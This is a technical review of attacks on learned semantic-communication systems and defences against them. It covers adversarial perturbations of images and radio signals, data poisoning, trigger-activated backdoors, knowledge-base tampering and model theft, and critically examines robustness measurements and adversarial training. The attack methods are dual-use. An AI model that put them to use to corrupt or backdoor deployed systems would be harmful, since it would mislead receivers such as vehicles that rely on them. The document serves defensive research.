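# Defending deep-learning semantic communication against adversarial examples, poisoning and model theft

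## How semantic communication works and where it can be attacked

Semantic communication uses trained encoders and decoders to send the meaning of data, or only the part of it that a task requires, without aiming to reproduce every bit. In 1949 Warren Weaver divided communication into three levels: the transmission of symbols, the exchange of meaning, and the effect of that exchange on the receiver. Engineers spent most of the next seventy years on the first level, and deep learning has since made the other two workable. In *Semantic Communications* (2022), Qin, Tao and colleagues give the example of a receiver that has to recognise the animal in a photograph. The transmitter extracts the features that identify a dog and leaves out the background, so it needs less energy and spectrum. They also acknowledge that semantic communication does not yet have a consistent definition.

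### From source to result

A conventional digital link works in separate stages. A compressor removes redundancy from the source, an error-correcting code adds a controlled amount back so that the receiver can repair damaged bits, and a modulator maps the coded bits onto radio symbols. The receiver undoes these steps in reverse order. None of the stages depends on what the data depicts. Claude Shannon's separation theorem justifies designing the stages separately, which in theory loses no performance when messages are very long.

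A semantic system merges the stages. Take a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small grey images of digits. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, simulated a system for sending such images. Each has 28 × 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. A neural network at the transmitter, the semantic encoder, turns them into as few as 40 numbers, and these go out directly as radio symbols. What arrives is

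$$y = hx + n,$$

where $x$ stands for the transmitted symbols, $h$ for the gain of the channel, which weakens and rotates them, and $n$ for random noise. Sagduyu and colleagues used the simplest simulated channel, additive white Gaussian noise, in which $h = 1$. A second network, the semantic decoder, maps the 40 noisy numbers back to 784 pixels, and a classifier then reads off the digit. Engineers call this kind of design deep joint source-channel coding, or DeepJSCC: one trained pair of networks replaces separate compression and error correction.

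Systems for text work in much the same way. The usual test bed is DeepSC, which Xie and colleagues built using the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Qin and colleagues reproduce one of its results, for the sentence "it is an important step towards equal rights for all passengers". The test used a simulated Rayleigh channel, in which $h$ varies randomly, as it does when a signal reflects off many surfaces. Each word was sent as eight symbols, making 88 for the sentence. DeepSC returned the sentence intact. A conventional system using Huffman compression and Turbo error correction returned "rt is a imeomant step tomdrt equal rights for atp passurerrs". An earlier joint coder returned "it is an essential way towards our principles for democracy".

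One sentence is weak evidence of average quality, but the last of those outputs shows how a learned decoder tends to fail. The joint coder's output is good English with the wrong meaning, so a reader without the original has no reason to doubt it, whereas the Turbo output is obviously wrong.

Engineers train encoder and decoder together, with a simulated channel between them, to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

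$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda L_{\text{task}}.$$

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how far the output is from the source, and the task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the receiver performs its task. Sagduyu and colleagues used mean squared error (MSE) over the pixels for $L_{\text{rec}}$. For $L_{\text{task}}$ they used the amount by which the classifier's loss exceeded its loss on clean images, and they set $\lambda = 0.2$. For several rounds, they alternated between retraining the autoencoder using the current classifier and retraining the classifier on the autoencoder's latest output. DeepSC's loss instead combines word-by-word prediction error with a term that rewards preserving information across the channel. In all these designs the training noise is random, so the networks learn to handle typical noise but are not trained against deliberately designed interference.

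Many systems give the transmitter and receiver a shared knowledge base of facts, word representations or past context, so that the transmitter can omit what the receiver can fill in. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes some designs that break a sentence into subject-relation-object triplets and send only the important ones. How much the transmitter can omit depends on what the receiver wants. Qin and colleagues give the example of a long sentence about a parked car, the building it stands in, the number of floors and the architect's name. For a receiver who wants only to find the car, "the ground floor of Smith Building" is enough. However, if the two ends hold different knowledge, a message delivered without error can still be misunderstood, as when one party reads "earth" as the planet and the other as soil.

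### Four measures

Two of the measures in this literature describe the quality of the output. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, compares the received sentence with the sent one by counting the word groups they share:

$$\log \text{BLEU} = \min\left(1 - \frac{l_{\text{sent}}}{l_{\text{received}}},\, 0\right) + \sum_n u_n \log P_n.$$

Here $l$ is the length in words, $P_n$ is the share of $n$-word groups in the received sentence that also occur in the sent one, and $u_n$ is a weight. The first term penalises output that is too short. (Qin and colleagues invert the ratio, which would penalise long output instead.) Suppose the sender transmits "my bicycle was stolen" and the receiver gets "my bike was stolen". Three of the four single words match, as does one of the three word pairs, so with equal weights on both, BLEU is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.33} = 0.5$, even though the sentences mean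 the same thing. Including three-word groups lowers the score to zero. Researchers therefore often report sentence similarity as well, which compares numerical representations of the two sentences from a pre-trained language model.

The usual measure for images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), $10 \log_{10}(\text{MAX}^2/\text{MSE})$, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. For pixel values from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels (dB). Higher is better, but PSNR weights all pixels equally, including those that make no difference to what the image shows.

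The other two measures describe the radio link. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the received power of the signal with that of the noise, so at 10 dB the signal has ten times the noise's power. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the attacker's received power with the signal's, so at −20 dB the attacker has a hundredth of the signal's power. Some researchers, including Sagduyu and colleagues, instead compare the attacker's power with the noise, using the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR). Subtracting the SNR from the PNR, both in decibels, gives the PSR. For example, an attacker at the noise level (a PNR of 0 dB) on a link with an SNR of 5 dB has a PSR of −5 dB, or about a third of the signal's power, which is substantial.

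### Attacks on a model in use

An adversarial example is an input or signal with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model err. The attacker has a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed under some measure of size, and looks for the change within that budget that does the most damage. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised, does it in one step. With $s$ for the source image, $c$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss of the whole chain from encoder to classifier,

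$$s' = s + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s, c)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_s L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the effects add up. With 784 pixels, an average gradient magnitude of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss rises by roughly 0.78. Random noise of the same size moves only about half the pixels in the right direction, so most of its effect cancels.

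Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$s_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(s_k + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s_k, c)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. PGD needs one gradient computation per step and usually finds a more damaging input than FGSM does within the same limit. Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so they replace $c$ with its label and move against the gradient to lower the loss for that label.

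The same mathematics applies to the radio signal. The attacker transmits a perturbation $\delta$ through a channel with gain $g$, and the decoder receives $y = hx + g\delta + n$. The budget is now a limit on power. The attacker also has to account for $g$ and for timing, because a perturbation that arrives late or rotated in phase may be no more effective than noise.

An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, so they must either estimate the gradient from many queries or build adversarial examples on a substitute model, which often work on the target too. Zhang and colleagues also describe attackers in between, who observe some internal signals such as the transmitted features or the receiver's confidence scores.

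Sagduyu and colleagues were early in attacking one semantic system through both its input and the wireless channel. They trained small feedforward networks on 60,000 MNIST digits and tested them on 10,000, entirely in simulation. Without an attacker, the system reconstructed digits with an MSE of 0.019 at 5 dB SNR and 40 channel uses. They then ran three attacks using FGSM. The first perturbed the image before encoding, as someone might by placing a small object in front of a camera. An untargeted perturbation of strength 0.3 cut the classifier's accuracy to 0.11, about the same as guessing among ten digits, while the MSE was 0.09. The second perturbed the signal at the decoder's input. Accuracy fell sharply even at a low PNR, whereas jamming with Gaussian noise had little effect until its power far exceeded the receiver noise. The third combined a weak image perturbation, of strength 0.1,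 with the radio perturbation, and accuracy fell faster than under the radio attack alone.

They concluded that an attacker can change the meaning while the reconstruction stays close to the original. Accuracy clearly fell, but the reported error is weak support for the claim of closeness. An MSE of 0.09 is nearly five times the figure without an attack. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as the reported errors suggest, PSNR drops from about 17 to 10.5 dB, and a receiver that returned the same flat grey for every digit would score an MSE of about 0.095. The attacked images may well have looked like the right digits to a person, since noise spread over a whole picture obscures shapes less than it raises the average error, but the MSE does not establish this. The results also call for caution because the attacker could take gradients through all the networks in the path, the channel had no fading, there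 was no defense, and the combined attack had two perturbation budgets while each single attack had one. For targeted attacks, the published success rates average only the most successful pairing for each digit, so a typical pair would do worse. The study is best read as a demonstration that both routes of attack work on a toy system.

### Attacks on training, and theft

Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the model updates to change what the model learns. The crude form mislabels samples. A subtler form, clean-label poisoning, alters the samples but leaves every label correct, so checking the labels does not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can shift the boundaries between meanings without lowering accuracy on ordinary data.

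A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and activates with a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in an image or, as Sagduyu and colleagues suggest for radio, a shift in the phase of the signal. The attacker adds the trigger to some training samples and changes the outputs the model is trained to produce for them. The trained model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker chose. Researchers also use this term for adversarial examples, and some of these researchers count any error as a success.

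Semantic systems often have to keep training after deployment to adapt to new channels and tasks. Many do this through federated training, in which devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server. A compromised device can then send a malicious update directly, without altering any data. An attacker can also add false entries to the shared knowledge base. These mislead both the encoder, which uses the knowledge base to decide what to leave out, and the decoder, which uses it to restore what was left out. Delaying synchronisation of the knowledge base is another possible attack, since it makes the two ends interpret the same message with different versions.

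Finally, model theft harms the model's owner before it affects any message. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses its outputs to build a working copy. The copy has commercial value, and it also gives a black-box attacker close to white-box access, because the attacker can compute gradients on it.

| Attack | Point of entry | What the attacker must know or control | When |
|---|---|---|---|
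| Adversarial source input | Image, text or scene, before the semantic encoder | The input, plus the weights, a substitute model or many queries | Use |
| Adversarial radio signal | Channel, before the semantic decoder | A transmitter in range and an estimate of channel and timing, plus the decoder's weights or a substitute | Use |
| Data poisoning | Training set | Some of the training samples; no need for the weights | Training or update |
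| Backdoor | Training set or model update, then the triggered input or signal | Some samples or one update, and later the trigger | Training or update, then use |
| Malicious federated update | Server that combines updates | One or more participating devices | Update |
| Knowledge-base tampering | Store shared by sender and receiver | Write access, or the means to delay synchronisation | Update or use |
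| Model extraction | Query interface, or a stolen device | Inputs of the attacker's choice and sight of the outputs | Use |

### Why encryption and error correction are not enough

Encryption, authentication and error correction guarantee that the output of one stage reaches the next unchanged, but they do not check whether the semantic features describe the scene correctly. For example, an attacker can alter the scene in front of a camera so that the semantic encoder turns a 7 into the features of a 2. The transmitter encrypts those features, attaches a tag that proves which device sent them, and adds an error-correcting code. The receiver corrects the transmission errors, checks the tag, decrypts the features and still gets a 2, even though every protection has worked. These protections also fail to detect poisoning. A signature on a model file certifies who issued the weights, but if the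 training data was poisoned, the rightful owner will unknowingly sign a backdoored model. Zhang and colleagues therefore call these mechanisms necessary but insufficient.

An over-the-air perturbation can corrupt the meaning of a message undetected by bit-level checks when the learned decoder works on the raw received signal, as in DeepJSCC, which has no separate code to correct the symbols and no bits to check. Where a system turns its features into bits and sends them under a conventional code, a passed checksum means that the decoder has almost certainly received what the encoder sent. A radio attacker must then overpower the code, which the receiver notices. The claim that a perturbation can corrupt the meaning while leaving bit error rates and checksums largely unaffected is therefore overstated for over-the-air attacks. Measurements are needed to show how much more fragile the fully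 learned link is than the coded one.

### How far the technology has come

In *Semantic Communications for 6G*, Zhang (2026) traces the field's growth from a handful of DeepJSCC prototypes in 2019 to a broad area of research. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026) describes a shift from small networks trained for one task to large pre-trained models. Most security experiments still concern the small, single-task networks.

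Standards have moved more slowly. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for each generation of mobile networks, approved its first 6G report, TR 22.870 on use cases and service requirements, in March 2026. TelecomTV's *3GPP* (2026) puts its length at over 590 pages. Semantic communication entered the drafting through a use case in which vehicles share what they perceive. 3GPP's service-requirements group accepted the proposal at its 110th meeting, according to *Semantic Radio Access Networks* (2025). A car asks for information about an area its own sensors cannot reach, and the base station authenticates the request and picks other vehicles to help. *Towards Native AI in 6G Standardization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how those vehicles then send AI-encoded features, which the system fuses and decodes into a map of the surroundings. A plausible but wrong map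 could have serious consequences for these vehicles.

Standards bodies do not always use the name when they take up the idea. The June 2025 draft of 3GPP's *Study on 6G Use Cases and Service Requirements* (2025) lists the case as "AI-driven multi-vehicle cooperative perception", and no clause title mentions semantic communication. None of the consolidated AI requirements in 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on End Of Drafting AI tables for approval* (2026), proposed a month before the report's approval, mentions it either. The International Telecommunication Union does use the name, but its report on semantic services for connected devices, *Requirement and Architectural Analysis for Semantic Communication Services for IoT* (2026), was still a draft five years after the project began.

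Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *6G as It Is Actually Being Built*, report that 3GPP is keeping conventional error correction for 6G radio, using the low-density parity-check type already in 5G. It is standardising how AI models are managed, delivered and monitored, but not the models themselves. The closest proposal to semantic coding that they describe would compress the reports phones send back about channel conditions. Its proponents say it cuts that traffic more than fivefold, but it remains an individual contribution without agreement. According to *Bridging the Semantic Gap in 6G* (2026), further progress depends on testable semantic measures, formats for features and knowledge bases that work across vendors, and security whose overhead does not exceed the size of a small sensor's message. 3GPP plans to freeze the first 6G protocols in December 2028, and commercial service should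 follow around 2030.

If early 6G carries semantic features, it will probably send them as bits inside conventionally coded packets. That would make attacks on the radio signal less effective, but it would not protect against a doctored scene, a poisoned training set, a false entry in the knowledge base or a stolen model. Since each vendor will supply its own neural networks, each will have to defend them.

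## Measuring how well an undefended system resists interference

To judge a defence, an engineer must compare the defended system with the same system undefended. Accuracy under an attack of fixed strength is a poor baseline because it depends on the strength the tester chose, and an attack that is too weak or too strong won't distinguish one system from another. The minimum attack power, which is the least power an attacker needs to cause a stated amount of harm, avoids this problem.

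Write $s$ for the source, $r = hx + n$ for the received signal without an attack, $\delta$ for the perturbation as it arrives at the receiver, and $f$ for the decoder. For a target error $D^*$, the minimum attack power is

$$\rho^* = \min_\delta \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\|f(r+\delta) - s\|^2 \ge D^*.$$

The squared norm sums over all the symbols in a message, so $\rho$ is, strictly speaking, an energy. To measure it, a tester takes each test message, enlarges the perturbation in small steps until the error passes $D^*$, and records the perturbation's energy. Dividing the average by the signal's energy gives a PSR that others can compare. The energy of a successful attack is only an upper bound on $\rho^*$, and a weak attack can make a system look more robust than it is, so the tester should try several attacks and keep the lowest figure.

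### The case for fragility

Most researchers expect that a neural link takes less power to disrupt than a conventional one. An early source of this belief is an experiment by Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*. Their networks sent four-bit messages, each in seven channel uses. The messages were ordinary data rather than semantic content, but the learned decoder works directly on the raw signal, as in DeepJSCC.

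The attacker did not know which message would be sent, so they needed one perturbation that worked for any message. They drew ten messages at random, looked for the smallest change that would make the decoder misread each in turn, and added these changes together, scaling the total back whenever it exceeded the power limit. In the black-box version, they did this on a substitute network and also allowed for random time shifts. When the perturbation had a quarter of the signal's power (a PSR of −6 dB), the neural link made more block errors than a conventional link using two-level modulation and a Hamming code, which protects four bits with three check bits.

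However, Sadeghi and Larsson designed the perturbation for a neural network and did not design one for the Hamming code. It damaged the Hamming code about as much as Gaussian noise of equal power did, as expected of an attack designed for a different target. The Hamming code also did better than the neural network under Gaussian jamming, which favours neither system, so the attack's design does not fully explain the gap. The experiment still does not show how well a conventional code would resist an attack designed for it.

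The belief persisted despite this gap in the evidence. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) repeated it with the same kind of conventional baseline. *Where to Defend?* (2026) describes DeepSC and similar systems as vulnerable to small perturbations, and Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) say much the same of autoencoder links in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*.

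### The smoothness bound

Zhang, Shao and colleagues, a different group from the survey's Zhang and colleagues, argued the opposite in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (March 2026). They attacked both kinds of system with methods designed for each and found that disrupting the learned one took up to 14 to 16 times more attack power. They also offered a mathematical explanation that starts from how quickly the decoder's output can change.

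Suppose that for any two received signals $a$ and $b$,

$$\|f(a) - f(b)\| \le G\,\|a - b\|.$$

The smallest $G$ for which this holds is the decoder's Lipschitz constant. With $G = 2$, for example, moving the received signal by one unit can move the output by at most two. The error under attack is then at most the error without the attack plus the movement the attacker causes:

$$\|f(r+\delta) - s\| \le \|f(r) - s\| + G\|\delta\|.$$

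Averaging over messages in the root-mean-square sense, with $D_0$ for the average error without an attack, gives $\sqrt{D^*} \le \sqrt{D_0} + G\sqrt{\rho}$, and so

$$\rho^* \ge \frac{(\sqrt{D^*} - \sqrt{D_0})^2}{G^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues get here through a linear approximation of the decoder, but the triangle inequality used above makes that unnecessary.

They do need the approximation for the next step, which is to estimate $D_0$. Channel noise $n$ moves the output by roughly $Jn$, where the matrix $J$ holds the decoder's slopes. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $N$ channel uses, the average energy of $Jn$ is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared singular values of $J$, which are its stretching factors in different directions. There are at most $N$ of them and none exceeds $G$, so noise contributes at most $N\sigma^2G^2$. Taking this as the whole of $D_0$ leads to

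$$\rho^* \ge \left(\frac{\sqrt{D^*}}{G} - \sqrt{N\sigma^2}\right)^2.$$

The result holds only while the bracket is positive. Squaring a negative bracket also gives a positive number, but that number is meaningless.

For example, suppose a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with 3,072 values from 0 to 1, is sent in $N = 768$ channel uses with one unit of energy each. At an SNR of 12 dB, the noise variance is 0.063, so $\sqrt{N\sigma^2}$ is 6.96. A target PSNR of 15 dB allows a squared error of 0.0316 per value, or $D^* = 97.1$ in total, so $\sqrt{D^*}$ is 9.86.

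| Lipschitz constant $G$ | Bracket | Least attack energy | As a PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.75 | 162.6 | −6.7 dB |
| 1 | 2.90 | 8.4 | −19.6 dB |
| 1.5 | −0.39 | No information | – |

Lowering $G$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the guaranteed energy by 19, and above about 1.42 the guarantee disappears. The guarantee depends just as much on the attacker's target. If the attacker only has to push the PSNR down to 20 dB, $\sqrt{D^*}$ falls to 5.54 and there is no guarantee even at $G = 1$.

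### Does training with noise make a decoder smooth?

DeepJSCC is trained with random channel noise, under which a decoder that is very sensitive to small input changes reconstructs badly. Training therefore pushes the decoder to be less sensitive, a pressure that is absent when an image classifier is trained on clean pictures. There is independent support for this argument. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) proves that training with added Gaussian noise can find the best worst-case estimator for one idealised denoising problem. In image denoising, networks trained this way were as robust as adversarially trained ones and needed only a fraction of the computation. The paper also shows that the method can fall short of the best estimator in other problems.

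Zhang and colleagues go further and say that low error under noise requires a small $G$. Their inequality shows only that a small $G$ guarantees a small noise error, not the converse. Random noise spreads over 768 directions and tests the decoder's average sensitivity, while an attacker needs only the single most sensitive direction. Suppose noise adds a total error of 9.7, equivalent to a PSNR of 25 dB. One direction could account for all of it with a stretching factor of $\sqrt{9.7/0.063}$, or about 12, far above the 1.42 at which the guarantee stops holding. Noise training probably does help, but the paper reports no measured $G$, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

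The proof also drops the decoder's error on a noise-free channel, which appears in the appendix but not in the final result. The error exists because a decoder that receives 768 numbers cannot restore 3,072 pixel values exactly. With $G = 1$ and a noise-free PSNR of 25 dB, restoring the term lowers the guaranteed energy from 8.4 to about 5.0. In the extreme case, a decoder ignores its input and always returns flat grey. It has $G = 0$, so the formula gives infinite robustness, but its PSNR is only about 12 dB on typical small photographs, which misses the 15 dB target even without an attack.

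The theoretical comparison with conventional systems has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues reason that an attacker can always just send Gaussian noise, which lowers the channel's capacity. Once capacity falls below the rate that a picture of the target quality requires, the error has to exceed $D^*$. For $M$ source values, this gives an upper limit on the attack energy a conventional system can withstand,

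$$\rho^* \le \frac{N|h|^2}{(M\Theta/D^*)^{M/N} - 1} - N\sigma^2,$$

where $\Theta$, the entropy power, measures how hard the source is to compress. They then call the learned system provably more robust wherever its lower limit exceeds this upper limit. But Shannon's limit applies to every system with the same bandwidth and power, including a learned one. Gaussian noise strong enough to defeat the best possible conventional design defeats DeepJSCC too, so a correct lower limit for DeepJSCC can never exceed the upper limit. Where the two formulas appear to say otherwise, one of them no longer applies or an approximation has failed. The theory offers a plausible reason for robustness, but the claim of an advantage depends on the experiments.

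### Attacking both systems

For the image experiment, Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, and the dimensions from the worked example. The learned system was a small convolutional DeepJSCC network with no added defence. The conventional system compressed each picture with BPG, a modern image format, and protected the bits with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. Each check in an LDPC code requires a small group of bits to have an even sum. The decoder passes estimates between bits and checks until every check holds or decoding fails.

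They used progressive gradient ascent against DeepJSCC. The attacker computes the direction in which the error rises fastest, moves the received signal 0.1 units that way, and repeats until the PSNR drops to 15 dB. They also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which jointly minimises the perturbation's energy and a penalty for missing the target, and found that it needed more power.

LDPC decoding has no usable end-to-end gradient, so the first attack uses the structure of the code instead. Before transmission, the attacker scores each bit by how many others it can influence through a shared check, how many short loops it belongs to, and how weakly the checks constrain it. Short loops let a wrong estimate return to its origin, where it is treated as independent confirmation. During transmission, the attacker pushes all the symbols towards the point where the receiver's estimates of their bits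 are least certain, giving high-scoring bits ten times the weight, and stops when decoding fails. In a second attack, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses blocks of ten symbols to mix with noise.

The other experiment concerned channel-state feedback, the reports a phone sends so that a base station can aim its antennas. The source was a simulated 32 × 32 matrix describing an outdoor channel, and the target error was −16 dB relative to the energy of the matrix.

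| Task and SNR | System | Attack | Reported power | PSR, if per channel use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 12 dB | DeepJSCC | Gradient ascent | 0.11 | −9.6 dB |
| Images, 12 dB | BPG and LDPC | Code structure | 0.0075 | −21.2 dB |
| Images, 12 dB | BPG and LDPC | Reinforcement learning | 0.022 | −16.6 dB |
| Channel feedback, 10 dB | DeepJSCC | Gradient ascent | 0.5 | −3.0 dB |
| Channel feedback, 10 dB | Quantiser and LDPC | Code structure | 0.031 | −15.1 dB |

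The paper defines $\rho$ as total energy, but its results make sense only as power per channel use. In QPSK, the four-point modulation used here, pushing even one noise-free symbol across a decision boundary takes an energy of 0.5, so a total of 0.0075 could not do it. Older work on codes also supports reading the figures as power per channel use. In *Diagnosis of weaknesses in modern error correction codes*, Stepanov, Chernyak and colleagues searched for the weakest noise that would defeat a 155-bit LDPC code and found a pattern with an energy of 10.08, all of it on 12 bits. Multiplying the reported figures by 768 to get total energy gives about 84 for DeepJSCC and 5.8 for the conventional system, which is the right order of magnitude.

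On that reading, DeepJSCC's 84 units are ten times the lower bound for $G = 1$ and about half the lower bound for $G = 0.5$. An attack cannot succeed with less energy than a valid lower bound, so either this decoder's $G$ is above 0.5 or the missing noise-free error must affect the comparison. Comparing 0.11 directly with 8.4 would wrongly suggest that the attack had broken the bound.

Work by Stepanov and colleagues also weakens the claim that nobody had studied targeted noise against LDPC codes. They aimed to predict rare decoding failures, but they solved the same minimisation problem. The decoder they studied failed at about half the noise energy that an ideal decoder for that code would withstand.

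### How much the ratios mean

The ratio of 14 depends on how good each attack is. With the weaker reinforcement-learning attack on the LDPC code, the ratio for images would have been 5. A better attack on DeepJSCC would also lower the ratio, and one may exist. Gradient ascent follows the steepest path to the target and stops there, without looking for a shorter one. The Carlini–Wagner attack is normally good at shrinking a perturbation after it succeeds, but Zhang and colleagues stopped it as soon as it reached the target. Ho and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm generally did more damage to autoencoder links than the earlier attacks they tested, so following the gradient may not find the minimum perturbation.

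The two attacks also cause different kinds of harm. The attack on DeepJSCC has to lower the picture's quality to a set level, while the attack on the conventional system only has to make decoding fail. The receiver can detect a failed LDPC block and request the data again, whereas DeepJSCC outputs a damaged picture without warning. A damaged picture may be better than none in a video call, but a missing picture may be safer than a wrong one when a car is looking for pedestrians.

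A target of 15 dB also favours the learned system. A conventional system's picture quality stays level as interference grows and then collapses, so the power needed to spoil the picture is nearly the same for any target below the normal quality. DeepJSCC degrades gradually, so less power would push its quality below a stricter target. *SecDiff* (2025) reports steadily worse pictures from an undefended DeepJSCC link as jamming grew on a fifth of its frequencies. At 15 dB the picture is only about 3 dB better than flat grey, which few applications could tolerate. A fair test would plot $\rho^*$ over a range of targets.

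Another problem with the channel-feedback comparison is that the two systems, as described, cannot have used equal bandwidth. The conventional system keeps 256 coefficients at 8 bits each, or 2,048 bits before error correction. The learned system has 256 channel uses, which can carry only 1,024 bits even with 16-QAM, the denser of the two modulations tested. The ratio of 16 is therefore weaker evidence than the ratio of 14.

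Mean squared error can also miss a successful attack, because it does not measure meaning. The SemAdv attack in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2023) changes the predicted class with little loss of image quality. An attacker who wants a wrong label may therefore need much less than the 84 units it takes to ruin the picture. For this reason, *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) measures both PSNR and classification accuracy. In its simulations, a waveform optimised against the receiver generally reduced accuracy more than Gaussian jamming of the same power. The minimum-power test can easily be adapted by replacing $D^*$ with a change of label.

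All these figures assume a very capable attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the attacker sees the received signal, including the receiver's random noise, before choosing the perturbation. This assumption is reasonable for a worst case and applies to both systems, but no real transmitter could do this. *DeepGuard* (2025) adds that attackers struggle even to set their transmit power, because they do not know how strong the legitimate signal is at the receiver.

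*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) shows how much an attack can depend on this knowledge. It simulated neural receivers followed by a 5G LDPC code and tested each perturbation on channels other than the one it was designed for. On those channels, two gradient attacks did no better than Gaussian noise. None of the three had any effect up to a PSR of −8 dB, and all three caused almost total block failure at 0 dB. The low powers in the image experiment apply to an attacker who knows the channel exactly, so a baseline should also include one who has to guess it.

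## Training the model on adversarial examples

The systems in the previous section were trained only with random noise. In adversarial training, the engineer also attacks the model with deliberate interference during training, and the model adapts until those attacks do less harm. All the extra work happens before deployment, so the defence adds no delay, bandwidth or hardware in use. However, it lengthens training and usually makes the model somewhat worse at handling unattacked messages.

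### The objective and the training loop

Write $\theta$ for the weights of every network in the chain and $\delta$ for the perturbation, wherever the attacker adds it. The engineer looks for the weights with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(s, c, \delta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The average runs over the training examples and the simulated channel. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate the objective with a loop:

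1. Take a batch of examples, hold the weights fixed, and use FGSM, PGD or another attack to find a damaging perturbation for each example.
2. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.
3. Move to the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones exploited weaknesses that the model may no longer have.

Each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training against five-step PGD takes roughly six times as long.

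If the engineer uses the same draw of wireless channel noise to compute the perturbation and update the weights, the model trains against an attacker who sees the noise in advance. Drawing fresh noise for the update makes the attacker weaker and more realistic.

Most designs also keep some clean data, and minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{train}} = \eta L_{\text{clean}} + \beta L_{\text{adv}}.$$

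### What the engineer has to choose

*A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides research on this defence into better ways to generate adversarial samples and better ways to optimise the model. The engineer must choose an attack, its strength, where it enters the system, and the share of clean training data.

FGSM takes the least compute to train on, but a model can learn to resist its one large step and still fail against several small ones, such as those PGD uses. PGD takes more compute and has become the usual choice. Some engineers instead train a separate network to generate perturbations. Training that network takes hours, but each batch then needs only one quick pass through it.

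The budget $\varepsilon$ sets the size of attack that the model learns to withstand. The model gains little if the budget is too small, but too large a budget lets the perturbation wipe out the content the model is supposed to learn from. Limiting the size of a perturbation also poorly limits how much it changes the meaning, because a tiny edit can reverse what a sentence means and a large one may not change it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes newer methods that train on changes that preserve meaning, or that directly minimise the worst-case loss of meaning.

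Training against attacks at one point of entry may do little against attacks at another. Fallahreyhani and colleagues simulated a single-branch image system on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained it on perturbed source images. The trained system reconstructed images much better than an undefended copy when PGD altered the source by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The same training gave only "limited protection" against an attack that transmitted a radio waveform with a tenth of the signal's power. Their proposed system therefore adds cleaning at the receiver, which a later section covers.

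Any reported gain also depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found DeepJSCC harder to disrupt than a coded link, and they attribute its resistance to training with channel noise. A fair comparison therefore requires training the undefended copy of the model over the same SNR range as the defended one, so that robustness due to channel noise isn't attributed to adversarial training.

### Masking and a shared codebook

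One of the earliest defended image systems came from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Semantic Communications Against Semantic Noise*. They imagined an attacker who downloads an image dataset, perturbs every picture slightly and uploads it again for others to use. Their training loop perturbs the model's weights as well as its inputs:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\nu\| \le \gamma\|\theta\|} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_{\theta+\nu}(s, c, \delta)\Big].$$

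For each batch, the engineer finds the damaging inputs, moves the weights by a small amount $\nu$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then updates $\theta$ to lower the loss at the shifted weights. With $\gamma = 0.01$, for example, $\nu$ could be up to 1% of the size of the weights. This is meant to avoid solutions that work only at one exact setting of the weights, since these tend to fail on new examples.

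The system's design also limits what a perturbation can do. The system cuts each picture into 196 patches, discards half of them and encodes the rest. It then replaces each patch's features with the nearest of 256 vectors in a codebook that the transmitter and receiver share, and transmits only that vector's index. If a perturbation shifts the features but the same vector is still the nearest, the lookup removes the perturbation completely. If another vector becomes the nearest, the receiver gets that one instead.

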